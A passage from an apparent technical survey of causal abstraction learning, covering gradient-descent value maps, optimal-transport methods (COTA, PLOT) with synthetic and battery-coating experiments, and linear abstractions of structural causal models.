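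A very low temperature makes the table almost perfectly binary but stops the learning. At T = 0.01, the same column becomes 1 and 0 to about 13 decimal places. Small changes in the weights then have almost no effect on the table, so the gradient is close to zero. Zennaro and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and found that learning suffered at 0.05 and below. They used 0.1 in their main experiments.

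For a square with intervened variable X and observed variable Y, let μ be the low-level table of P(Y) under do(X), and ν the corresponding high-level table. The full loss is

```
λ × max over squares of JS( V_Y μ , ν V_X )  +  Σ over maps, Σ over rows i of ( 1 − max over j of V[i, j] )
```

The first term is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the two paths of any square. The second is the surjectivity penalty, which is computed from the largest entry in each row. A row adds 0 if at least one low-level value maps fully to its high-level value, and 1 if no low-level value maps to it at all. The constant λ, set to 10 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two terms.

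The penalty also discourages meaningless exact solutions, which become possible when fractions are allowed. In the two-laboratory example, suppose the map for Smoking sends half of every group to "smoker" and half to "non-smoker", while the map for Cancer classes 28% of patients as cancer cases whatever their diagnosis. Intervening and then abstracting always gives a cancer probability of 0.28. Abstracting and then intervening gives 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.14, which is also 0.28. The error is therefore zero, even though the maps discard all the information about the patients.

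With λ = 10, this solution has a total loss of 2, all of it from the surjectivity penalty. The correct map has a total loss of 0, and the map that swaps only the values of Smoking has a distance of 0.224 and a total loss of 2.24. A meaningless fractional map therefore has a lower loss than a binary map with one mistake. A low temperature makes such fractional solutions harder to reach, because two weights in a column must be almost equal to produce an even split.

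At each training step, the algorithm computes the loss and adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. As the worst square improves, another may become the worst, and the algorithm then starts to correct that one. Because squares share maps, correcting one square also changes others.

If users weight the squares by priority, the weights should add up to the number of squares. Otherwise the weights also change the balance between the error and the surjectivity penalty.

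Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Where it stops depends on the random starting weights, so the standard remedy is to train several times from different starting points. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest Jensen-Shannon loss. That loss doesn't include the surjectivity penalty, so this choice can favor a model that leaves one of the high-level values unused.

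### Results on the synthetic scenarios

Zennaro and colleagues ran the independent, sequential and joint learners ten times on every scenario, with 500 training steps per model. They rounded the learned tables to zeros and ones and added up the absolute differences from the entries of the best map. A low-level value assigned to the wrong high-level value changes two entries, so each such mistake normally adds 2 to the distance. The averages over the four scenarios were:

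| Learner | Distance to best map | Jensen-Shannon loss | Surjectivity penalty | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 3.25 ± 2.06 | 0.50 ± 0.31 | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 3.74 |
| Sequential | 1.45 ± 1.55 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 7.10 |
| Joint | 0.85 ± 0.64 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 8.12 |

The joint learner made the equivalent of less than half a mistake per run, compared with about one and a half for the independent learner. Its advantage over the sequential learner is less certain, because the gap of 0.60 is smaller than the spread of either method's results. In the extended scenario, the joint learner's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant, although all three reached a low loss. The researchers suggest the difference comes from information the squares share, which is consistent with the example of the swapped smoking levels.

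The joint learner was the slowest, but only about 14% slower than the sequential one. The figure for the independent learner is based on solving all the squares in parallel. The basic scenario has only one square, so nothing is shared and the comparison effectively depends on the other three scenarios.

The averages also hide a large difference between scenarios. The joint learner's average distance on the v-structure scenario was 3.00. If the four scenarios count equally, this accounts for 0.75 of its overall 0.85, so it was nearly always right on the other three. The best map for the v-structure scenario has no error above 0.21, but the learned maps had an average error of 0.28 in two of the three squares. The learner usually missed the best map even though this scenario has only 56 candidates and it chose among ten starting points.

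For problems of this size, enumeration is clearly better. The case for gradient descent depends on larger problems, where nobody can compute the best map to check how close the learned map is to it.

### What a low loss says about the map

In the v-structure scenario, removing the surjectivity penalty lowered the loss but moved the learned maps further from the best one. The number of wrong assignments, out of eight, rose from about one and a half to two and a half. The change in loss was well within the variation between runs, but the increase in distance was statistically significant.

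One map learned without the penalty sent no low-level value to one of the two high-level values of smoking, much like the map that labels everyone a non-smoker.

The experiment shows why a low loss is weak evidence for a map. The best map must have a low worst-case error compared with other surjective maps, but many wrong maps can have a low loss too. Some leave out high-level values, and others make mistakes that barely raise the error in the chosen squares, such as swapping smoking levels that lead to cancer probabilities of 0.33 and 0.36. Checking that the map is surjective and looking at the error in each square separately both help, but neither check can prove that the map is correct.

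In the synthetic experiments, Zennaro and colleagues define the true map as the one with the lowest worst-case error among all candidates. The distance to it therefore measures how well gradient descent minimised the loss, not whether the loss selects the right map. The collapsing and v-structure scenarios have no exact map, so a different loss could have made a different map the "true" one. The loss in the results table also differs slightly from the quantity that defines the true map, because it adds the distances over all squares instead of taking the largest.

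### Two laboratories that coat battery electrodes

The same paper applies abstraction learning to the manufacture of electrodes for lithium-ion batteries. Its authors believe this was the first real-world application of abstraction learning between structural causal models. A machine spreads a wet coating on the electrode, and the coating then dries. The mass of dry coating per unit area, called the mass loading, directly determines the battery's energy density. Operators control the mass loading partly through the comma gap, an adjustable gap in the coating machine.

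Two groups had collected data on this process. The Laboratoire de Réactivité et Chimie des Solides (LRCS) in France published 656 measurements from 82 combinations of settings. The Warwick Manufacturing Group (WMG) in Britain recorded a coating machine for about three hours, measuring the mass loading at 800 positions every eight seconds.

Neither group had a complete causal model, so the researchers built two small ones:

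- The high-level model, for LRCS, has one arrow, from comma gap to mass loading. The gap takes three values: 75, 100 and 200 micrometres.
- The low-level model, for WMG, has arrows from comma gap to mass loading at two locations. The gap takes six values: 75, 110, 150, 170, 180 and 200 micrometres.

They selected the data that the two groups could share, 64 samples from LRCS and 239 from WMG. They averaged the 100 central measuring positions at WMG into two values and divided all mass loadings into five equal-width bins. They estimated each model's probability tables from the observed frequencies.

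The value map for the comma gap translates six values into three. The map for mass loading translates the 25 combinations of bins at the two WMG locations into five bins. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings with 50 starting points each, trained every model for 10,000 steps, and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The learned map for the comma gap was close to binary and surjective. It matched 75 with 75 and 200 with 200, and placed the intermediate values in roughly increasing order. The loss does not require this order, because the algorithm treats the gaps as unordered labels. The researchers point out that a map that shuffles the gaps and compensates by shuffling the mass loadings could also have a very low loss.

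The map for mass loading was harder to interpret. Some of the 25 combinations never occur in the data, such as the lowest bin at one location paired with the highest at the other. Their columns have no effect on the error, so the algorithm can fill them in arbitrarily.

To test whether the abstraction was useful, the researchers translated the WMG data into the LRCS format and used them to help predict mass loading. They held out one comma gap at a time, trained a linear regression on the remaining data, and measured the mean squared error on the gap they had held out:

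| Training data | Test data | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRCS, other gaps | LRCS, held-out gap | 1.86 ± 1.75 |
| LRCS, other gaps, plus all translated WMG data | LRCS, held-out gap | 0.22 ± 0.26 |
| LRCS and translated WMG data, other gaps | LRCS and translated WMG data, held-out gap | 1.22 ± 0.95 |

The errors are in squared bins. Without WMG data, the predictions were typically off by about 1.4 bins out of five. With translated data, the typical error was about half a bin when the data included the missing gap and about 1.1 bins in the third task, where it did not. The third task also has a different test set, so the fall in squared error from 1.86 to 1.22 does not measure the benefit of the additional data alone. The researchers report that the additional data helped only in some cases, and they attribute this to an imperfect abstraction and noise from the translation.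 Felekis and colleagues later reported lower errors on all three tasks with a method based on optimal transport.

The improvement from 1.86 to 0.22 is large, but the comparison favors the abstraction. LRCS contributed only three gaps, so the regression without WMG data had to predict the third from the other two. Almost any reasonable data about the missing gap would have helped. Both groups also measured the same quantities, and the researchers had already converted them to the same units. Someone could have written a plausible map by hand, matching each gap with the nearest one and averaging the two mass loadings. The three tasks do not include such a map, so they cannot show that learning improved on it.

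WMG had no measurements at gaps of 75 or 200 micrometres. The researchers extrapolated them from the other WMG data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves, which they restricted to straight lines. When they held out the LRCS measurements at either gap, the translated data that replaced them therefore included extrapolated values.

The battery study also shows how hard the algorithm's requirements are to meet in practice. The algorithm assumes that both models are correct, but here they were estimates, and the LRCS tables were estimated from 64 samples. The algorithm cannot distinguish an error in these tables from a real difference between the laboratories, so it adjusts the value maps to fit both. It also requires variables with finitely many values, but mass loading is continuous and had to be divided into bins. Finer bins would preserve more detail in the measurements,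 but they would leave fewer samples for estimating each probability and enlarge the search. With ten bins instead of five, the mass-loading map alone would have 100 columns and ten rows.

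## Learning the map by optimal transport

The gradient-descent algorithm requires both complete causal models, but the two battery groups had only measurements. Felekis and colleagues removed this requirement with Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions (COTA), which learns a map from samples, the two causal graphs and omega. They describe it as the first method to learn abstractions from observational and interventional data without complete models. It uses optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another.

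### Maps and plans

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move earth from excavations to embankments with the least effort. The modern version of his problem moves probability instead of earth. It starts with two distributions and a cost for moving one unit of probability from each starting state to each destination. Monge's problem is to find a function that turns the first distribution into the second at the lowest total cost. Such a function can merge states but can't split one, because it sends all the probability at a starting state to the same destination.

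In the smoking example, dropping tar is a function of this kind, and under do(Smoking = 1) it reproduces the high-level cancer probability of 0.42. But suppose the second laboratory has only an experiment with 100 smokers, of whom 45 developed cancer. No selection of the four low-level probabilities (0.40, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.18) adds up to 0.45, so no Monge map exists.

Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version of the problem allows splitting. Its solution is a transport plan, a table that records how much probability moves from each state to each destination. Here is one for the 100 smokers, with a cost of 1 for each unit of probability that moves between "cancer" and "no cancer":

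| Low-level state (Smoking, Tar, Cancer) | To (1, 1) | To (1, 0) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

The row totals must equal the low-level distribution and the column totals must equal the high-level one. These totals are the plan's marginals. Among all tables with the right marginals, the optimal plan minimises

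```
Σ over x, x' of  C[x, x'] × P[x, x']
```

where P[x, x'] is the probability that moves from low-level state x to high-level state x', and C[x, x'] is the cost per unit. The plan above costs 0.03, which is the minimum, because 0.03 of the probability has to change from "no cancer" to "cancer".

Dividing each row by its total turns the plan into a stochastic map, which assigns every low-level state a distribution over high-level states. The map sends the state "smoker with tar and no cancer" to "cancer" with probability 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%, and to "no cancer" otherwise.

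Abstraction needs transport plans, which can split a state's probability, when merging states can't make the two models' probabilities match. With finite samples, merging almost never can. Felekis and colleagues argue that plans are needed because the models have different numbers of states, but that isn't quite the reason, since a Monge map can go from eight states to four by merging.

### Entropy and Sinkhorn iterations

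The plan above isn't the only optimal one, because the extra 0.03 could have come from smokers without tar at the same cost. Exact solutions are also slow to compute for large tables. A standard remedy for both problems is to subtract ε × H(P) from the cost, where H(P) = −Σ P ln P is the entropy of the plan and ε is a positive constant. Entropy is high when a plan spreads probability widely, so a larger ε gives a more spread-out plan. With this term, there is exactly one optimal plan.

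Ignoring tar leaves a two-by-two problem that shows the effect:

| ε | Cancer → cancer | No cancer → cancer | Cancer → no cancer | No cancer → no cancer | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

In the last row, each entry is the product of its two marginals (for example, 0.42 × 0.45 = 0.19). The destination is therefore independent of the starting state, so the plan contains no information about which states correspond.

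The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the entropic plan by repeated rescaling. It starts from a table with entries exp(−C[x, x']/ε), which for ε = 0.5 are 1 for a match and 0.14 for a mismatch. It scales the entries for each destination so that they add up to the required total, then does the same for each starting state. The second step slightly changes the destination totals, so the algorithm repeats both steps. In this example, the first rescaling gives starting totals of 0.46 and 0.54 instead of the required 0.42 and 0.58, and further rounds remove the difference. The computation in each round is proportional to the number of entries in the table.

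### One plan for every pair of interventions

COTA applies this to abstraction by pairing each low-level intervention with its translation under omega. Each pair has a set of samples at each level, and the two sets don't have to come from the same units. The algorithm counts how often each state occurs and computes one transport plan per pair, including the pair with no intervention. It assumes that the causal graphs have no cycles, that there are no unobserved common causes, and that the independencies in the data match those implied by the graphs.

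The plans need a cost, and it isn't obvious how far the low-level state (1, 0, 1) is from the high-level state (1, 1), since they don't even have the same number of entries. Felekis and colleagues take the cost from omega. A state is compatible with an intervention if it has the values that the intervention fixes. Their cost, the ω-cost, is

```
C[x, x'] = number of interventions
           − number of interventions i for which x is compatible with i
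             and x' is compatible with omega(i)
```

In the smoking example, take five low-level interventions: do nothing, do(Smoking = 0), do(Smoking = 1), do(Smoking = 0, Tar = 1) and do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1). The high-level model has no tar, so omega keeps only the part about smoking. The state (1, 1, 1) and the high-level state (1, 1) are both compatible with doing nothing, with do(Smoking = 1), and with do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1) and its translation. The cost is therefore 5 − 3 = 2. The full set of costs is:

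| Low-level state | To (0, 0) | To (0, 1) | To (1, 0) | To (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smoker without tar | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-smoker with tar | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoker without tar | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Smoker with tar | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The transport cost is lower for sending smokers to smokers than to non-smokers, as it should be. But no intervention on the list sets the cancer variable, so the cost doesn't depend on whether the patient or the destination has cancer.

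Under do(Smoking = 1), every plan with the right marginals therefore has the same cost, and the entropy term selects the one in which the high-level state is independent of the low-level state. COTA then labels 42% of smokers as cancer patients regardless of their diagnosis. In the other plans too, the high-level value of cancer is independent of the low-level state once the high-level value of smoking is fixed. The omega-based cost can only align variables that interventions fix.

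### Linking the plans

The plans for different interventions describe the same two causal models, so their marginals must satisfy the truncated factorisation. If a state is compatible with an intervention, its probability under the intervention is its observational probability divided by the probability that the intervened variables would have taken their assigned values without the intervention, given their direct causes. All other states have probability zero.

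For example, the state (1, 1, 1) has an observational probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Under do(Smoking = 1) it has probability 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. Under do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1) it has probability 0.40/0.8 = 0.50, because 80% of smokers have tar.

These three interventions form a chain, in which each one fixes everything the previous one did and possibly more. COTA finds all the maximal chains, meaning those that no further intervention on the list can extend, and solves for the plans of each chain together. It chooses the plans P₁, P₂, ... that minimise

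```
Σ over i of  [ κ × Σ C[x, x'] P_i[x, x']
               + λ × δ(P_i, P_i+1)  +  λ' × δ'(P_i, P_i+1)
               − μ × H(P_i) ]
```

where every plan must have the marginals found in the samples. The term δ measures how far the low-level marginals of neighbouring plans are from satisfying the truncated factorisation, and δ' does the same at the high level. Felekis and colleagues measure this with either the Frobenius norm, which is based on squared differences, or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The four weights κ, λ, λ' and μ are non-negative and add up to 1. In the main experiments, λ and λ' are equal.

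The terms δ and δ' in this objective have no effect on the solution. They depend on the plans only through the marginals, which the samples fix, so every allowed set of plans has the same δ and δ'. Of the weights, only the ratio of μ to κ matters. The best weights in the chain experiment were 0.81 for the cost, 0.17 for the causal terms and 0.02 for entropy. Weights of 0.976, 0 and 0.024 have the same ratio of μ to κ, so they should give the same plans. The causal graphs enter the calculation only through δ and δ', so the solution doesn't depend on them either.

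An appendix describes a variant, Approximate COTA, that avoids this. It compares neighbouring plans entry by entry, after dividing by the same kind of factor. If the do-nothing plan sends 5% of a state's probability to a certain destination, the plan for do(Smoking = 1) should send about 5% there too, because dividing a whole row by 0.2 leaves its proportions unchanged. This restricts the plans in a sensible way, since a single map would have to treat the state the same way in both. Felekis and colleagues present this version as a simplification that halves the number of constraints, but it is the one in which the causal terms can affect the answer.

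### From many plans to one map

Felekis and colleagues prove that the COTA objective is jointly convex in the plans of a chain, so every local optimum is also a global one. If μ is positive, the objective is strictly convex, so there is a single best set of plans for given weights. Gradient descent on the value maps has no such guarantee.

But the theorem covers only the plans, not the map. Each plan reproduces its own high-level distribution exactly because its marginals are fixed. The objective doesn't include the abstraction error, which arises only when COTA averages the plans into one map. That map can be poor for every intervention even though each plan is exact. Felekis and colleagues call for more theoretical work on whether the estimated maps exist and are unique.

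COTA can average the plans and then divide each row by its total, or it can turn each plan into a stochastic map and average the maps. Averaging the plans first gives more weight, for each state, to the interventions under which that state is more common. For example, the state (1, 1, 1) has probability 0.08 with no intervention and 0.50 under do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1), so the plan for do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1) counts about six times as much for this state as the plan for no intervention.

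Averaging the maps gives them equal weight, which is a problem when a state never occurs under some of the interventions. For example, the plan for do(Smoking = 0) contains no smokers, so it has no proportions for them, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what to use instead.

The running time is on the order of N + K × D³ log D, where N is the number of samples, K the number of maximal chains and D the larger of the two numbers of states. Felekis and colleagues put the running time of the entropic version at D² with Sinkhorn algorithms. Both versions have trouble with large models because D grows exponentially with the number of variables. Eight yes/no variables have 256 joint states, which is manageable, but twenty have more than a million. COTA also needs a finite list of states, and Felekis and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

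### The chain experiment

To evaluate COTA, Felekis and colleagues removed one pair of distributions, learned a map from the rest, and measured its error on the removed pair. They repeated this 50 times for each synthetic scenario and searched 100 combinations of weights. Their simplest scenario is the smoking–tar–cancer chain, with interventions on smoking alone and on smoking and tar together.

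They compared COTA with simpler uses of transport. One solves for each plan independently, without causal terms or entropy, and averages the plans. Another does the same but averages the maps. The last computes a barycentre, a kind of average distribution, at each level and finds a single plan between the two. They also replaced the ω-cost with one based on the Hamming distance, which counts differing entries. The Jensen-Shannon errors were:

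| Method | ω-cost | Hamming cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COTA, averaged plans | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.087 ± 0.007 |
| Independent plans, averaged | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.093 ± 0.004 |
| Independent plans, maps averaged | 0.023 ± 0.022 | 0.169 ± 0.022 |
| Barycentres | 0.233 ± 0.142 | 0.323 ± 0.074 |

(The COTA row uses the Frobenius norm for the causal terms.)

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the cost function. Switching from Hamming to the ω-cost lowers the error of independent plans from 0.093 to 0.013. Switching from independent plans to COTA then lowers the error only to 0.010, a difference smaller than the spread of COTA's results. The two methods tie at 0.011 on the Wasserstein error. COTA also benefited from a search over weights, while the independent plans had a single setting. The barycentres do badly, presumably because blending all the interventions at each level loses the information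 about which ones belong together.

Felekis and colleagues conclude that the causal terms help, because the best weights had a positive λ. But those terms are constant for plans with fixed marginals, so something else must explain the result. For instance, changing λ while holding κ or μ fixed also changes the ratio of μ to κ, and a numerical solver may not enforce the marginals exactly.

Approximate COTA is a fairer test of linking the plans. With the ω-cost it reached 0.008 ± 0.001, again close to the independent plans. With the Hamming cost it reached 0.036 when it compared plans by Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.125 when it used the Frobenius norm, against 0.093 for independent plans. So linking the plans can help a lot when the cost is poor, but it can also make the results worse.

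The more serious question is whether a low error means a good map here. Compare two maps with the two laboratories' numbers. One drops tar and keeps the patient's diagnosis. The other keeps smoking but replaces the diagnosis with a random one, drawn with probability 0.42 for smokers and 0.14 for non-smokers. Their cancer probabilities are:

| Low-level intervention | Keep the diagnosis | Random diagnosis | High-level model |
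| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| do(Smoking = 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| do(Smoking = 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| do(Smoking = 0, Tar = 1) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| do(Smoking = 1, Tar = 1) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The random map has no error, while the sensible map fails whenever someone intervenes on tar. The ω-cost leads to maps like the random one. A Hamming cost makes COTA favor matching cancer with cancer, which raises the error on these interventions. At least part of the ω-cost's advantage in this experiment may therefore come from discarding the diagnosis. The map with the higher error would be better for translating individual patient records.

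### Fewer interventions, more variables

In a second version of the chain scenario, the only interventions were do(Tar = 0) and do(Tar = 1), which correspond to interventions on cancer in the high-level model. This time, when COTA averaged the maps, the Hamming cost gave a lower error than the ω-cost (0.229 against 0.249). Independent plans with the Hamming cost also had an error of 0.229, so COTA's other terms did not reduce this error.

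Felekis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small number of interventions, which makes the ω-cost almost uniform. Their evaluation method probably makes this worse. If the cost also omits the removed pair, then removing do(Tar = 1) leaves no intervention that connects states with tar to any particular states. In the first version, removing do(Smoking = 1) still left an intervention on smoking and tar together, which also connects smokers with smokers. An intervention list needs some redundancy before the ω-cost can be used to predict the effects of an intervention left out of the list.

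LUCAS, a larger synthetic model of lung cancer, tests the method with more variables. The low-level model has eight, including anxiety, peer pressure, smoking, genetics and coughing. The high-level model has three: environment, genetics and lung cancer. The Jensen-Shannon errors were:

| Method | ω-cost | Hamming cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COTA, averaged plans | 0.287 ± 0.014 | 0.287 ± 0.014 |
| COTA, averaged maps | 0.263 ± 0.005 | 0.263 ± 0.006 |
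| Independent plans, averaged | 0.306 ± 0.009 | 0.387 ± 0.002 |
| Independent plans, maps averaged | 0.294 ± 0.008 | 0.350 ± 0.005 |
| Barycentres | 0.294 ± 0.047 | 0.414 ± 0.040 |

COTA has the lowest errors, and unlike in the chain scenario, the gap to independent plans is larger than the spread. Strangely, the choice of cost makes no difference to COTA, though it matters a lot to the other methods. One possible explanation is that the search over weights chose a large entropy term, which would make the cost nearly irrelevant and the plans close to independent of the starting state. On the Wasserstein error, the best COTA result was 0.044, compared with 0.045 for independent plans and 0.044 for barycentres.

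An error of 0.263 is also much higher than the 0.010 in the chain scenario. The paper doesn't report the lowest error that any map could achieve on LUCAS, so we don't know whether a better map exists.

### The battery data again

Felekis and colleagues also applied COTA to the electrode-coating data from the two battery groups. Every intervention set the comma gap, to 75, 110, 180 or 200 micrometres in the low-level model and to 75, 100 or 200 in the high-level one. With averaged maps, the Jensen-Shannon error was 0.220 for the Hamming cost and 0.379 for the ω-cost. Independent plans with the Hamming cost had an error of 0.228.

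In this example, no intervention on the list includes a gap of 150 or 170 micrometres, so the ω-cost is the same whichever high-level state these gaps are mapped to. A Hamming cost can at least match 75 with 75 and 200 with 200. Because nobody can set the mass loading directly, the ω-cost also doesn't depend on it, even though the map's main purpose is to translate it.

Which map is best also depends on the error measure. The map with the lowest Jensen-Shannon error, 0.220, has a Wasserstein error of 0.053. Averaging the plans instead of the maps gives a Wasserstein error of 0.006, but a Jensen-Shannon error of at least 0.263.

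For the regression tasks, Felekis and colleagues used averaged plans and the ω-cost. They compared the mean squared errors with those of the 2023 gradient-descent algorithm:

| Training data | Test data | Gradient descent | COTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRCS, other gaps | LRCS, held-out gap | 1.86 ± 1.75 | 1.40 ± 1.39 |
| LRCS, other gaps, plus all translated WMG data | LRCS, held-out gap | 0.22 ± 0.26 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
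| LRCS and translated WMG data, other gaps | LRCS and translated WMG data, held-out gap | 1.22 ± 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.55 |

COTA has the lower error in every row, but the two columns should be identical in the first, because that task trains and tests on LRCS data alone and involves no abstraction map. The two sets of experiments must therefore differ in some other way, such as in the data preparation or the regression itself. This difference could also explain the gaps in the other rows, which are about as large in relative terms (14% and 34%, compared with 25% in the first).

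A second reason for caution is that the paper describes no step that also holds out the gap when COTA learns the map. If COTA learned the map from all the gaps, its transport plans contain the LRCS distribution of mass loadings at the held-out gap. With a cost that doesn't depend on mass loading, translating a WMG measurement then largely amounts to drawing a value from LRCS distributions, including the one the regression is supposed to predict. The battery results show that abstraction learning can be run on real samples without specifying complete models, but they are weak evidence that transport gives a better map than gradient descent.

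### Matching variables instead of states

Later work uses transport for other purposes. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* uses the Wasserstein distance to define a set of noise distributions to which a map must be robust. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) take a trained neural network as the low-level model and use the transport plan to match high-level variables with locations in the network, rather than states with states.

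Chang and colleagues avoid comparing states that have nothing in common by comparing effects on the output, which both models share. They take two inputs, replace the value of one high-level variable for the first input with its value for the second, and record how the output changes. They do the same with groups of the network's internal activations. Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives each variable and each group a list of effects. The cost of matching a variable with a group is the squared distance between their lists. The transport plan has one row per variable and one column per group, so it is far smaller than a table of joint states.

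Most locations in a large network are irrelevant to a given variable, but an ordinary transport plan would have to send probability to all of them. Chang and colleagues use unbalanced transport, which replaces the strict condition on the marginals with a penalty for deviating from them. They keep the condition for the high-level variables and relax it for the network, so irrelevant locations can receive almost no probability. The same change would let COTA's causal terms affect the plan, since its marginals could then move toward the truncated factorisation, subject to a penalty.

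In a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, interventions based directly on the transport plan came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of distributed alignment search, a gradient-based method that learns which directions in the network's activations to intervene on. Using the plan only to choose where that method searches made it about 20 times faster, with about the same accuracy.

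Such a plan gives where to intervene and how strongly, but it is not an abstraction map in the sense of tau because it doesn't translate a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. Chang and colleagues also note that high accuracy supports a match only for the input pairs they tested and does not establish an exact abstraction.

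## Linear maps learned from paired samples

COTA has to infer which states correspond, because its samples at the two levels come from different units. Paired samples make this unnecessary. If both lung cancer laboratories had examined the same 50 patients, each patient's two records would give an input to the map and the corresponding output. If the map is also linear, ordinary regression can find it.

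Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, worked out when one linear causal model can be an abstraction of another. They used this result to build Abs-LiNGAM, an algorithm that learns the map and both models. The algorithm doesn't need interventional data, causal graphs or omega.

### Linear models

In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its noise term. The weights form a matrix W, where W[k, l] is the direct effect of variable k on variable l. The model and its solution are

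```
x = W'x + e        so        x = F'e,   with F = (I − W)⁻¹
```

The second equation is the reduced form, which expresses every variable in terms of noise alone. Entry F[k, l] is the total effect of variable k's noise on variable l, summed over all directed paths from k to l. For example, in a chain with weights 2 and 3, one extra unit of noise in the first variable raises the third by 6.

The high-level model has the same form, with variables Y_1, Y_2, ..., noise u and weights m_ij. The map is tau(x) = T'x, so the relevant variables of Y_j are those with non-zero entries in column j of T.

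Massidda and colleagues define consistency strictly. The two paths must agree for every setting of the noise, not just in distribution, and for every possible intervention, not just those on a chosen list. Omega follows from tau by Beckers and Halpern's rule.

Taken literally, this is too strict, for the same reason as with do(Tar = 1) in the smoking model. If Y_1 = X_1 + X_2, the rule translates do(X_1 = 1) as "do nothing". The proofs avoid this problem by covering only interventions that fix all the relevant variables of one or more high-level variables. They also assume that the graphs have no loops, that the low-level noise terms are independent, and that effects along different paths never cancel exactly.

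### Groups, paths and blocks

Under these assumptions, two high-level variables cannot share a relevant variable. To hold Y_1 constant, an experimenter has to fix all its relevant variables, because any left free would still vary with their own noise. Suppose Y_1 and Y_2 share a relevant variable. The high-level graph has no loops, so at least one of the two has no effect on the other. Suppose Y_1 has no effect on Y_2. Intervening on Y_1 would fix the shared variable and therefore change Y_2, which contradicts the high-level model. Every such linear abstraction is thus constructive. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that something similar holds more generally.

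The low-level graph also limits which variables can form a group. A path is direct if the map drops every variable between its ends. If any relevant variable of Y_1 has a direct path to a relevant variable of Y_2, the high-level graph must have an edge Y_1 → Y_2. That edge requires every relevant variable of Y_1 to have a direct path to some relevant variable of Y_2. So either all the variables in a group have a direct path to a given other group, or none do.

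In the chain X_1 → X_2 → X_3, the map Y_1 = X_1 + X_2, Y_2 = X_3 violates this condition. Changing do(X_1 = 0, X_2 = 1) to do(X_1 = 1, X_2 = 1) raises Y_1 from 1 to 2 but has no effect on X_3, because X_1 affects X_3 only through X_2. In the high-level model, a change in Y_1 must change Y_2, so no choice of edge weights can remove the violation.

Variables that the map drops can still affect the high-level model. The map for the smoking model drops tar, but the noise in tar helps determine who develops cancer, so it becomes part of the high-level noise for Cancer. (That model isn't linear, but the same idea applies to linear models.) The block of a high-level variable consists of its relevant variables and every dropped variable with a direct path to them, so tar is in the block of Cancer.

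Blocks can overlap even though groups of relevant variables cannot. If the map drops a common cause, such as the environmental stress that causes both smoking and cancer, it belongs to both blocks and the two high-level noise terms are dependent. Massidda et al. (2026) remove this dependence by adding high-level variables to an incomplete set.

If the blocks don't overlap, they follow the high-level causal order, so when Y_1 comes before Y_2, the whole block of Y_1 can come before the whole block of Y_2. Variables outside every block have no effect on any relevant variable, so they can come last and the abstraction can ignore them.

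### The weight condition

A pair of models can satisfy all these graphical conditions and still have the wrong weights. Let t_j be the entries of T for block j, with zeros for dropped variables, and let W_jj contain the weights inside the block. Define

```
s_j = (I − W_jj)⁻¹ t_j
```

Each entry of s_j is the change in Y_j when the noise of one variable in the block rises by one unit, counting all paths inside the block. If W_ij contains the weights from block i to block j, the condition is

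```
W_ij s_j = m_ij t_i        for every pair of blocks i, j with Y_i before Y_j
```

(The main text of the paper has s_i on the left, but the proof and the example use s_j.)

This follows from considering a one-unit increase in one variable in block i, with everything else outside block j held fixed. The variable's row in W_ij gives its direct effect on each variable in block j, and multiplying that row by s_j gives the change in Y_j. In the high-level model, Y_i changes by the variable's entry in t_i, so Y_j changes by m_ij times that entry. These two changes in Y_j must be equal.

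Massidda and colleagues prove that the weight condition and the block order are together necessary and sufficient for a consistent abstraction. Checking consistency under infinitely many interventions therefore reduces to checking a finite list of equations.

### An example with four variables

Let Y_1 = X_1 + X_2 and Y_2 = X_3 + X_4, with a high-level edge Y_1 → Y_2 of weight 1. At the low level, X_1 affects X_2 with weight 1, and there is no edge between X_3 and X_4. Then t_1 = s_2 = (1, 1), so the condition requires each row of W_12 to add up to 1. The edge from X_1 to X_2 doesn't matter here because an intervention on Y_1 fixes both X_1 and X_2.

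The table gives three choices of weights and the resulting changes in Y_2, compared with do(X_1 = 0, X_2 = 0):

| Effect of X_1 on (X_3, X_4) | Effect of X_2 on (X_3, X_4) | do(X_1 = 1, X_2 = 0) | do(X_1 = 0, X_2 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −2) | 1 | 1 |
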